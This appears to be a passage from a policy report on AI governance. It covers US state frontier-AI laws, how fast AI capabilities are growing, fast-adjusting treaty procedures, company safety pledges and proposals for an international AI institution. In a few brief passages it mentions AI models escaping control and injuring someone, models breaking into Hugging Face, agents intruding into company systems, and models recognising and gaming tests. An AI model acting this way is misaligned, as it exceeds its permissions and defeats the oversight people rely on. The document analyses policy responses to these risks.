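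The Illinois audit does not solve this problem because it checks whether a developer complies with its own standards. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, an auditor could therefore approve a company whose safeguards were inadequate from the start. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the law bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and requires the developer to publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. However, Latham & Watkins note that the developer hires the auditor, which leaves room for the "evaluator shopping" that Anthropic has warned about.

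Suppose that in February 2028 a developer learns that one of its models has escaped its control and injured someone. The developer would have to report the incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Illinois would also require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, according to Wilson Sonsini. If the developer offered the model in the EU, it would have to report there too, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

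In practice the developer would probably prepare one report for the earliest deadline and adapt it for each authority. The remaining differences are mostly administrative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York requires developers to register and limits its law to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, whereas California's law has no such limit. A company that failed to report in all three states could face up to $3 million in penalties for a first violation. This is 0.6 per cent of the lowest annual revenue at which the main duties apply, so it would inconvenience such a company but hardly threaten it.

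Erdélyi and Goldsmith feared that separate laws would diverge and become hard to reconcile. These three laws have stayed similar because each legislature could copy the one before. New York even brought its law closer to California's after passing its own bill. According to KPMG, the governor negotiated changes with the legislature, which introduced them as a separate bill in January 2026. The bill the legislature originally passed also required audits, but that requirement was dropped during negotiations that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says industry heavily influenced. Illinois then included an audit requirement in its own law.

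None of the states has to approve a model before release. In the pathogen example, the company would have to follow its own framework. But a worrying laboratory test result would probably not count as a critical safety incident, so the 72-hour deadline would not apply. The EU could do more once the model was on its market, because the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it.

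### What a two-year negotiation costs

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued for *t* months, the length would grow by a factor of

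2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times during a two-year negotiation, a roughly hundredfold increase. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, or a few days' work. By the end of the talks that would grow to about 2,700 hours, so diplomats would have to regulate systems that could carry out projects taking more than a year of full-time work.

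The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's 2025 estimate of about seven months would give only elevenfold growth in two years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, although the task lengths were much less certain. Changing a doubling time of 3.6 months by 10 per cent either way gives two-year growth of between 67 and 170 times.

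A hundredfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not mean a hundredfold increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's data on its own internal use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those of the tasks that models completed inside the company. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If real work is the better guide, negotiators have considerably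 more time.

Lawmakers may not have more time for every hazard, even if AI improves slowly at ordinary office work. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests showed that a dangerous skill can arrive suddenly.

Delay also matters more for some rules than for others. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours makes as much sense for a model that works alone for a year as for one that works alone for a day. A list of approved tests or a compute threshold can be outdated before it takes effect. Slow negotiation therefore does the most damage when the treaty fixes such details permanently, or when no general duty applies in the meantime.

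### Treaties that change without new ratification

Treaties normally change through amendments, which can take years and bind only the states that ratify them. Two older treaties avoid this for their technical rules.

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds all of them without new ratification. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. The 1990 adjustments took effect in about eight months. An amendment from the same meeting, which added new chemicals and needed ratification, took more than two years.

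The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets safety standards for merchant ships. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. Several packages of amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never entered into force. Under the 1974 version, amendments to most technical rules take effect on a set date unless enough governments object, a procedure known as tacit acceptance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to bring a new security code for ships and ports into force within 19 months of adopting it.

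| | Montreal Protocol adjustment | SOLAS technical amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | At least six months | At least six months |
| Vote | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | Two-thirds of the member governments voting in the Maritime Safety Committee, with at least a third of all members present |
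| What can stop it after the vote | Nothing in the treaty | Objections from more than a third of members, or from members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage |
| Does it bind a state that disagrees? | Yes, unless the state leaves the treaty | No, if the state objects in time |
| When it takes effect | Normally six months after official notice | Normally at least 18 months after official notice |

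Members of the Montreal Protocol cannot use an adjustment to add a new chemical. To cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, they needed a full amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. They adopted it in 2016, and it entered into force in 2019. An AI treaty written around training computation could have the same problem if developers found a way to make models more dangerous without using more computation.

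National courts may also refuse to apply a decision that the legislature never approved. In 2006 a US appeals court held that it could not enforce a later decision by the protocol's members on exemptions for a pesticide. The members' decision was not an adjustment, but the ruling shows why a government might need national legislation before an international body's new rules can bind its companies.

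The voting rules would work differently for AI. If drafters copied the maritime rule but counted computing power instead of ships, the United States could block any change alone, because on Gomes's figures it has well over half of the world's AI computing power. If they copied the Montreal Protocol's two majorities and one group consisted only of the United States and China, each would have a veto, because a majority of that group would require both.

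The next table applies METR's doubling time to each procedure. The treaty figures use the shortest normal period, starting when members receive the proposal.

| Procedure | Months | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, from adoption, if nobody objects | 3 | 1.8 times |
| Digital Omnibus, from proposal to force | 8 | 4.7 times |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 12 | 10 times |
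| SOLAS technical amendment | 24 | 100 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to force | 39 | 1,800 times |

By this measure, tacit acceptance as practised in shipping treaties would be no faster than a two-year treaty negotiation. Its advantage is that governments know when a new rule will take effect unless enough of them object. An AI treaty would need the same default with much shorter waiting periods. The director-general's emergency power in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would be faster still, but it would allow only temporary changes.

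### What companies did with their promises

Soft law should be clearly faster than legislation. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define the threshold at which a model's risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that threshold. No legislature could have imposed similar duties on companies in so many countries so quickly.

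The companies' record since then is mixed. By the end of 2025, METR had found published frameworks from 12 companies. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published its final version six months later. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

Companies have also revised the promises themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate protection in advance. Both had a serious reason, since a company that stops alone may be overtaken. A binding rule would be most useful in this situation, because it would hold the competitor back as well.

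The commitments were more successful as a draft for legislation. The duty to publish a framework became law in California 16 months after the Seoul summit, and a company that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty there. The EU combines soft and hard law differently. Its code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the AI Act still binds Meta, which must show in another way that it complies.

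The New Delhi declaration has much less content. After the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, 86 countries signed it, including the United States and China. This is evidence that governments with very different policies will still agree to a common text. But the declaration promotes voluntary initiatives and contains no concrete commitments, so nobody will be able to say in two years whether the signatories kept their word.

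The Seoul commitments were no more binding, but they specified a document to publish and a date to publish it by, so outsiders could count which companies had done so. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, precision made a difference even though obligation was low. Criticism may have helped get the late frameworks published, although companies that expected regulation would have had their own reasons to publish them.

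### Features that matter more than the label

In their comparison of six trade-offs, Erdélyi and Goldsmith treat flexibility mainly as an advantage of soft law. The Montreal Protocol is a strong counterexample because its limits on chemicals are both binding and adjustable. A voluntary promise, by contrast, can be so flexible that a company drops it when keeping it becomes expensive.

The treaty for a preventive institution could set out general duties and leave the details likely to change to an annex. In the pathogen example, the treaty might oblige developers to test whether a model gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that does. The annex would list the accepted tests and passing scores. If models learned to recognise a test, members could replace it within weeks, and the general duty would apply in the meantime. Courts and inspectors would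 have to decide what counts as serious help in cases the annex did not cover, so companies would face more uncertainty than under a fixed list.

What happens when members do nothing matters as much as how they vote. If a rule takes effect unless members object, a distracted parliament cannot block it by failing to act. But a procedure that makes rules easy to tighten can also make them easy to loosen, and companies have more to gain from lobbying for an exemption than most citizens have from opposing it. The treaty could therefore require a larger majority to weaken a limit than to strengthen it. The Digital Omnibus has a milder safeguard, which lets the Commission waive duties that overlap with product safety law only where that law protects people equally well.

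The EU's experience also shows that quick procedures are not enough when the supporting work is late. An institution that could change a threshold in 30 days would still need measured evidence for the new figure, finished tests and trained inspectors. An advisory body could do much of this work while governments negotiated, so even people who want binding rules soon have a good reason to begin with one.

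Independent checking would make both voluntary and binding rules more effective. A company may keep a voluntary promise if outsiders can see a violation. Legally requiring a company to follow its own framework achieves little if nobody else reviews that framework. An auditor should therefore be able to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois law does not require.

Governments will probably find it hardest to accept a duty that can grow after they have signed. The maritime opt-out reduces this loss of sovereignty and works tolerably well for ships, because a vessel that ignores a safety rule still has to enter other countries' ports. In AI, the state most likely to object to a stricter limit is the one whose company is about to exceed it, and an opt-out would let that company continue.

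## Will governments build the institution before a disaster?

A treaty binds only the states that join it, even if it has excellent rules for tightening its limits. Sceptics expect governments to join an AI treaty only after AI has killed people. Past agreements partly support this view, but governments have sometimes acted before a disaster, and have sometimes failed to agree even after one.

### Four earlier attempts

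When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, it had lifeboat places for just over half of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and about 1,500 died. Its owners had broken no rule on lifeboats, because British regulators set the number by a ship's tonnage and their 1894 scale stopped at 10,000 tons, less than a quarter of the *Titanic*'s size. In January 1914, delegates from 13 countries agreed on the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which required a lifeboat place for everyone on board. The First World War kept it from taking effect as planned, and its successor entered into force only in 1933.

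The history of nuclear weapons shows that even a disaster may not lead governments to build an effective institution. In June 1946, ten months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no state could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Either order would have left one side exposed while it waited for the other. The Soviet Union abstained when a UN commission approved the plan that December, the Security Council never adopted it, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb in 1949.

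The IAEA, founded in 1957, had a more modest role. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons let the agency check the nuclear material they declared. Iraq was a member in good standing, but after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site the agency had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to places a state has not declared. Each state decides whether to accept it.

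Governments acted earliest on the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy it. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone could identify a person made ill by ozone loss. Scientists were still debating the hole's cause, and the most convincing evidence came out after the signing.

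### Why some governments agreed early

Several things made the Montreal Protocol easier to reach. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when substitutes seemed feasible. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans, and its companies preferred a rule that also bound their foreign competitors. Members agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and gave developing countries ten more years to comply.

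Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but the US government opposes a global authority, and nothing can replace a more capable model as new refrigerants replaced CFCs. These are major obstacles to an early agreement to halt development. They are smaller obstacles to an agreement on testing, since a company can still sell its model after testing it.

The nuclear agreements depended on a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and expected help with civilian nuclear power in return. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but they drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else, but those excluded would probably object.

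Governments have also banned some weapons before anybody used them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind soldiers. Governments gave up little by agreeing to these bans, because their armed forces had other ways of doing the same job.

These cases cannot support a firm rule about when governments act. People remember them because they were dramatic, and they differ in too many ways to isolate what mattered. The Montreal Protocol does not fit the rule that governments agree only after a disaster, and the Baruch Plan shows that a disaster may not be sufficient. Even if all four main cases had fitted the rule, that would not establish it, because a rule that is right only half the time would fit four randomly chosen cases one time in 16 (0.5⁴).

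The ozone hole was an alarming observation rather than a catastrophe. The nearest AI equivalent so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion did limited damage but was hard to dismiss, and within two months of its disclosure a group of governments was asking for an international institution.

### What the new international bodies can do

Three international AI bodies began work or signed up members in July 2026, and none of them appears able to regulate a developer. Two belong to the United Nations. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both to a report by an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up. Governments committed to the idea in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly created the two bodies in 2025.

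The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. UN News' *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Its members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. According to Brookings, the panel has a three-year mandate, and its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared these would politicise its evidence.

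The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where every member state can speak. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. In the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments evidently worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it.

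The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, but no Western power joined. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

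According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), WAICO's aim under the agreement is to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua mentions no power to make binding rules, license models or inspect developers. The agreement may still include such powers, but they would have been the most important news about the organisation. Participants in a discussion at Brookings saw WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Even if WAICO could regulate, its rules would apply to companies in China and the other member states but not to those in the United States.

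WAICO is not yet the core of a closed bloc. Kazakhstan helped to found it three weeks after joining the American-led Pax Silica group, and in September signed a mainly Western appeal for international oversight. Kazakhstan might help to connect the three efforts, though taking part in all of them has also let it avoid choosing between them.

### The calls for something stronger

The President of the Republic of Finland published the appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Its signatories were the president of the European Commission and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China did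 not sign.

The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

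The signed text is much weaker than the headlines about a global oversight body suggested. The signatories did not promise to create an institution or propose that it have the power to stop anything. Crossing their threshold would only trigger a meeting. They also asked companies for mandatory testing without saying who would make it mandatory. Still, it is significant that so many governments publicly supported the idea of an institution that does more than advise.

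Other governments had different priorities at the General Assembly that week. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, which would go further than the statement his foreign minister had signed. South Korea proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits. Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

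On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands. The signatories include Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or the leading Chinese developers. The developers that signed promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover a model like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

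The Paris signatories were more cautious about institutions. They agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The criticism is fair on enforcement. The companies promised to comply strictly with standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, but this adds little where the authorities require little. In June, for example, President Trump signed an order that invites American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

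Guterres has set the most definite deadline. At the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also describes the summit's Call to Action, which asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants proposed that regions share pools of AI chips. The host countries' main interest was therefore similar to the one governments had expressed in Geneva.

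The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the framework would require states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards needed against those risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He is stepping down after ten years in office, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet his deadline.

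Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency for the same purpose. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered his country as an "honest broker" for one set of global principles, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist such limits. On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

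The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact or insist on wording that commits it to nothing. Burnham could instead invite only willing members to sign, but the compact would then resemble the September statement.

G20 leaders will first meet under the American presidency, in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect AI to be a major topic. In July, however, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit as a setting for talks between Trump and Xi. Those talks could matter more for AI than any agreement signed by all 20 members.

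In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. By early December 2026 they had not done so.

### Why commitment may be harder than verification

The US government rejects international control of AI partly because it wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. Chinese leaders have shown more enthusiasm for international organisations, but they have not offered to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories. Participants in the Brookings discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without evidence of human-level AI. They expected little from the United Nations unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as incidents involving downloadable models.

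The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that better verification will not solve this problem. It was responding to Anthropic's promise in June 2026 to research the systems that a credible pause would need. The group had once promoted a neutral international organisation to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and it concluded from that experience that the obstacle was rival states' unwillingness to commit themselves, not the difficulty of working out what to do.

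The argument is that leading states expect military and commercial advantages from AI, so each has a reason to break a pause while the others keep to it, and that nobody could force a country as powerful as the United States or China to stop even if inspectors caught it breaking the pause.

A simple example shows when this is right. Suppose two states each choose either to restrain their AI companies or to race, and the numbers measure how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

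| This state's choice | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if winning is worth little | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if winning is worth a lot | 5 | 2 |

If the other state restrains its companies with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q*. If winning is worth little, racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better whenever *q* is above two-thirds. Both states would then like an agreement and need only enough confidence in each other, which verification can supply.

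If winning is worth a lot, racing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is always more than 4*q*. A state would race even if it were certain that the other state would not. Accurate inspections alone would not change its decision, as the Internet Governance Project argues.

However, the group overlooks a penalty that needs no world police. A state that discovers cheating can start racing again. Suppose the cheat enjoys an outcome of 5 for a share *s* of the period, until the other state finds out, and then gets 2 for the rest. Cheating is worse than lasting restraint if

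5*s* + 2(1 − *s*) < 4

which is true when *s* is less than two-thirds. Fast verification can therefore make a commitment worth keeping, even when winning is worth a lot. This reply fails if a short lead is decisive, because the other state would then have no time to respond. Fear of such a lead seems to be exactly what makes AI different from most arms control.

The value of winning the AI race depends on whether the winner could control its AI. Trump has said that whoever masters AI first will win, but someone who expects a superintelligence to escape its makers should see little value in building it first. Convincing evidence of that danger could do more to bring about an agreement than better cameras in data centres. Warnings can also make an agreement less likely. The Internet Governance Project thinks Anthropic's account of AI risk reinforces the American tendency to see AI as a weapon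 against China. A government that hears mainly about the technology's power may decide it needs more of it.

The group's argument applies best to a global pause, the proposal it was written to refute. States give up much less by reporting accidents or comparing tests. Rivals can also agree to narrow rules that suit them both. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement included no inspections and required neither side to give up anything it wanted.

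### A coalition of willing states

At least 24 countries have signed the September statement, the Paris Declaration or both. They could set up an institution without waiting for the United States or China. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) favors a distributed network over a central institution, on the grounds that a network would respond better to the pace of AI development.

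Such a coalition could bargain with more than access to its markets. The Netherlands signed both texts, and makers of advanced chips depend on the Dutch company ASML. Germany and Japan also have companies that the chip industry would struggle to replace. In principle, the coalition could refuse to supply chip factories whose customers ignored its rules.

The coalition would probably not dare to restrict ASML's exports. ASML's machines contain American technology, so the United States could retaliate, and chips that companies already own would keep working. Many coalition members also depend on American AI. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and participants in the Brookings discussion said many of its members wanted reassurance that Washington would not cut off their access to frontier models. These governments are unlikely to start a trade dispute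 over how American companies train those models.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows that a coalition can limit a weapon without the major powers, but also that its members may leave when a powerful outsider makes them feel unsafe. Governments adopted it in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Trade in the mines nearly ended, and the United States, which never joined, restricted its own use for long periods. After Russia invaded Ukraine, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided that they needed mines again and left the treaty. Finland, Estonia and Latvia also signed the September statement.

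### Bayer's organisation led by the EU

Judit Bayer of the Budapest University of Economics and Business argues in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* that the European Union should start the institution, because it has experience of regulation and can win trust more easily than the United States or China. The organisation would deal only with catastrophic risks, leaving out privacy, bias and market regulation, on which governments with different values are unlikely to agree.

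States, companies, researchers and civil society groups would have equal representation. They would sign a short charter on transparency, non-malicious use and minimum precautions, and regions that wanted stricter rules could add their own. States could veto the basic standards but not their technical enforcement. A rapid-response body and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours.

Bayer's most original idea is for the organisation to enforce the charter by keeping a register of the application programming interfaces (APIs) that give access to high-risk models. Companies usually sell access to their strongest models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A company that broke the charter would lose its registration or appear on a public list of violators, and the organisation could have access keys revoked. Registered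 services would use a new internet address ending, .aiapi, which the organisation would set up with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

The organisation can end a registration in a day, while a trade sanction may take months. Customers could also see at once whether a service was certified. In the pathogen example, if the company began selling access to its model, the organisation could quickly warn customers and withdraw the registration.

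The register would not apply to the model before then, and it would not cover models that people download and run themselves. Bayer accepts that developers could use unregistered or copied APIs and closed systems, but expects visibility and reputation to create pressure anyway. She also suggests the scheme would avoid state coercion and treaty ratification. That seems too optimistic, because a company can keep an unregistered service running at another internet address unless a government or an essential supplier cuts it off. The United States would have influence here too, since ICANN is a Californian corporation.

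The EU's neutrality is also open to doubt, because Chinese officials may not see a member of Pax Silica as an honest broker. Bayer's narrow mandate is more persuasive than her choice of leader, and another group of countries could adopt that mandate.

### Treaties that wait for other countries to join

A treaty can also be written to take effect only after enough countries have ratified it, so that no member has to act alone. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until it had at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. A government could therefore ratify it without fearing that its companies would bear the cost while most of their competitors did nothing.

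A treaty's condition for taking effect has to suit the distribution of power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States refused in 2001, but the others reached the threshold when Russia ratified, and the treaty took effect in 2005 without limiting the largest emitter. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 countries it names. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified.

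An AI treaty could set its condition in computing power, of which the United States has about three-quarters and China about 15 per cent.

| Condition for taking effect | Countries that could block it by staying out |
|---|---|
| Ratification by 20 countries | None alone |
| Countries with two-thirds of the computing power | United States |
| Countries with 90 per cent of the computing power | United States, China |

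Countries other than the United States together have only about 25 per cent, so setting the threshold for the treaty to take effect any higher gives the United States a veto. A threshold above 85 per cent also gives China a veto. If drafters want the treaty to bind both countries, they have to accept that either can prevent it from taking effect.

Treaty drafters could limit the damage from a holdout by bringing the duties into force in stages. Incident reporting, joint tests and protection for whistleblowers are useful even if a rival does nothing, so they could begin after 20 ratifications. Limits on training could wait until both the United States and China had joined. A government that feared falling behind could then sign without risking its position, and the institution would have staff and working methods before the harder rules applied. It is unclear whether a conditional promise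 would put any pressure on Washington, and the nuclear test ban treaty suggests that a holdout can resist such pressure for decades.

### What an institution without the United States could prevent

The institution could prevent some harm inside its members' borders. Members could require safety tests for models on their own markets, regulate their own developers, screen orders for synthetic DNA and warn one another when an AI agent broke into a company's systems. These measures would make misuse harder wherever the model came from. If China joined, the institution would also cover the second-largest group of frontier developers.

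The institution could not stop an American company from training a dangerous model, using it internally or losing control of it. If the company in the pathogen example were American, the institution could alert DNA suppliers and health agencies, provided somebody told it about the test result, but it could not order the company to secure the weights.

The Paris Declaration partly gets around this, because OpenAI and Anthropic made promises that their own government did not. But the US government could probably overrule them. For example, it might keep foreign evaluators away from an unreleased model by using powers like those that made Anthropic withdraw two models.

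A limited institution would also be in place if the United States changed its mind. The IAEA had inspectors, a legal basis and 34 years of experience when it learned of Iraq's secret programme, yet it took six years to agree on stronger inspections. Governments that had to create an agency after an AI accident would probably need longer. An existing institution would help only if the accident left enough time to strengthen it.
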